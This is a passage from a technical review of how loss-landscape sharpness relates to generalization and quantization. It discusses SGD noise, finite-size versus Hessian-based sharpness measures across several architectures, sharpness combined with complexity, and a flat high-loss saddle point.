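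Xu, Beneventano and colleagues also found that more uneven noise led to a larger Hessian trace in nonlinear networks, including a transformer. To check the mechanism, they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, and it stopped getting sharper. They suggest that uneven noise may also explain why language models are sharp, since a word like "the" is often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. The theory covers only small learning rates and describes where training ends, not how it gets there.

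### Measuring further from the minimum

All of this evidence concerns sharpness alone. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharpness explains generalization better when combined with a measure of the network's complexity, and whether it matters how far from the minimum sharpness is measured.

They used magnitude-adjusted versions of λmax and the trace. Each came in an infinitesimal form, computed from the Hessian, and a finite-size form, computed by actually moving the weights. Leaving out the adjustment, the finite-size λmax at a distance σ is the largest value, over all directions v of length 1, of

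[L(w + σv) + L(w − σv) − 2L(w)] / σ²

For a quadratic loss, this measure equals the ordinary λmax at any distance. In Li, Ma and Cui's flat basin with steep walls, the curvature across the basin is zero at the centre. But at a distance of 0.3 the loss is 20 on both sides, so the formula gives 40/0.09, or about 444.

For each architecture, Cheng and colleagues trained 48 or more networks with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01. Across all pairs of these networks, they counted how often the flatter one had the larger gap between test and training loss. If flatness were unrelated to the gap, this would happen in 50% of pairs.

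| Network | λmax | Finite-size λmax | Trace | Finite-size trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 57.2% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 13.3% |
| VGG13 | 63.6% | 32.8% | 63.3% | 21.2% |
| ResNet18, no batch normalization | 59.5% | 30.2% | 63.4% | 19.1% |
| VGG13, no batch normalization | 55.6% | 27.8% | 56.8% | 17.5% |
| WideResNet | 42.0% | 12.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| Vision transformer | 77.3% | 55.3% | 84.8% | 26.6% |
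| WideResNet, no batch normalization | 59.5% | 49.1% | 58.1% | 46.3% |
| Vision transformer, no layer normalization | 39.4% | 26.5% | 39.4% | 32.0% |

The infinitesimal λmax did worse than chance in six of the eight settings. The finite-size version did better in all eight, and the choice of distance generally mattered more than the choice between λmax and the trace. At the distance used here, measuring the finite-size trace involves changing each weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. This is a large change, comparable to very low-bit rounding in Li, Liu and colleagues' Llama model.

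Confidence may explain why networks that were flatter by the infinitesimal measures so often had higher test loss. A more confident network, with larger outputs, has less curvature on the training examples it gets right but higher loss on the test examples it gets wrong. Because the comparison used loss rather than accuracy, it may have partly ranked the networks by overconfidence.

To account for complexity, Cheng and colleagues counted only pairs in which one network was both flatter and simpler than the other. When they measured complexity by the length of the weight vector, the infinitesimal λmax was wrong for 33.0% of these pairs in ResNet18 without batch normalization, and the finite-size version for 6.0%. When they used the size of the network's outputs instead, the error rates were 3.9% and 1.7%. When they pooled four architectures, the error rates with output size stayed low, at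 4.1% for the infinitesimal λmax and 1.7% for the finite-size version, but those with weight-vector length rose to 62.3% and 27.7%.

These rates look better than the ones in the table partly because they leave out every pair in which the two measures disagree. For WideResNet without batch normalization, no combination of measures got the error rate below 27.7%, so even two measures together don't always explain which networks do well on new data. The study also did not quantize any of the networks.

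### Flat, with a high loss

The loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has one more point where the gradient is zero, at (0, 0). The network there outputs 0 instead of 1, and the loss is 0.5. The Hessian has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. λmax is therefore 1, which is half the lowest value it takes at any minimum. Choosing the point with the smallest λmax would select (0, 0), even though the loss is 0 at every minimum.

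Some measures of sharpness make this worse. Dinh and colleagues adapt one from Keskar and colleagues that divides the largest nearby rise in loss by 1 + L, where L is the loss at the solution. For small distances, this makes (0, 0) look three times as flat as (1, 1) instead of twice as flat.

Trained networks, too, can lie in flat regions of the loss and perform poorly, like the 1-bit Llama model in *WinQ* and the 4-bit encoder of Baldi and colleagues. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues found that training on wrong labels can produce networks that lie in very flat regions and do poorly on new data.

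Mason-Williams and colleagues seem to report the opposite. When they randomized 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the Fisher–Rao norm of a ResNet18 rose from 0.031 to 108. But they measured the norm on the original labels after training the network to give different answers for many of those images, so its loss on the original labels would have been high. Relative flatness, measured on the same data, rose only from 33.7 to 38.6.

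A quantized network's loss is its loss before rounding plus the increase caused by rounding. A flat network whose loss goes from 0.50 to 0.51 is therefore still worse than a sharp one whose loss goes from 0.10 to 0.30, even though the sharp network's loss rose 20 times as much. The loss before rounding is also needed to interpret λmax, which may be small because the network is correct and very confident or because training stalled far from any good solution. A paper that reports λmax should therefore also report the loss at the same weights and on the same data, along with the loss after rounding.
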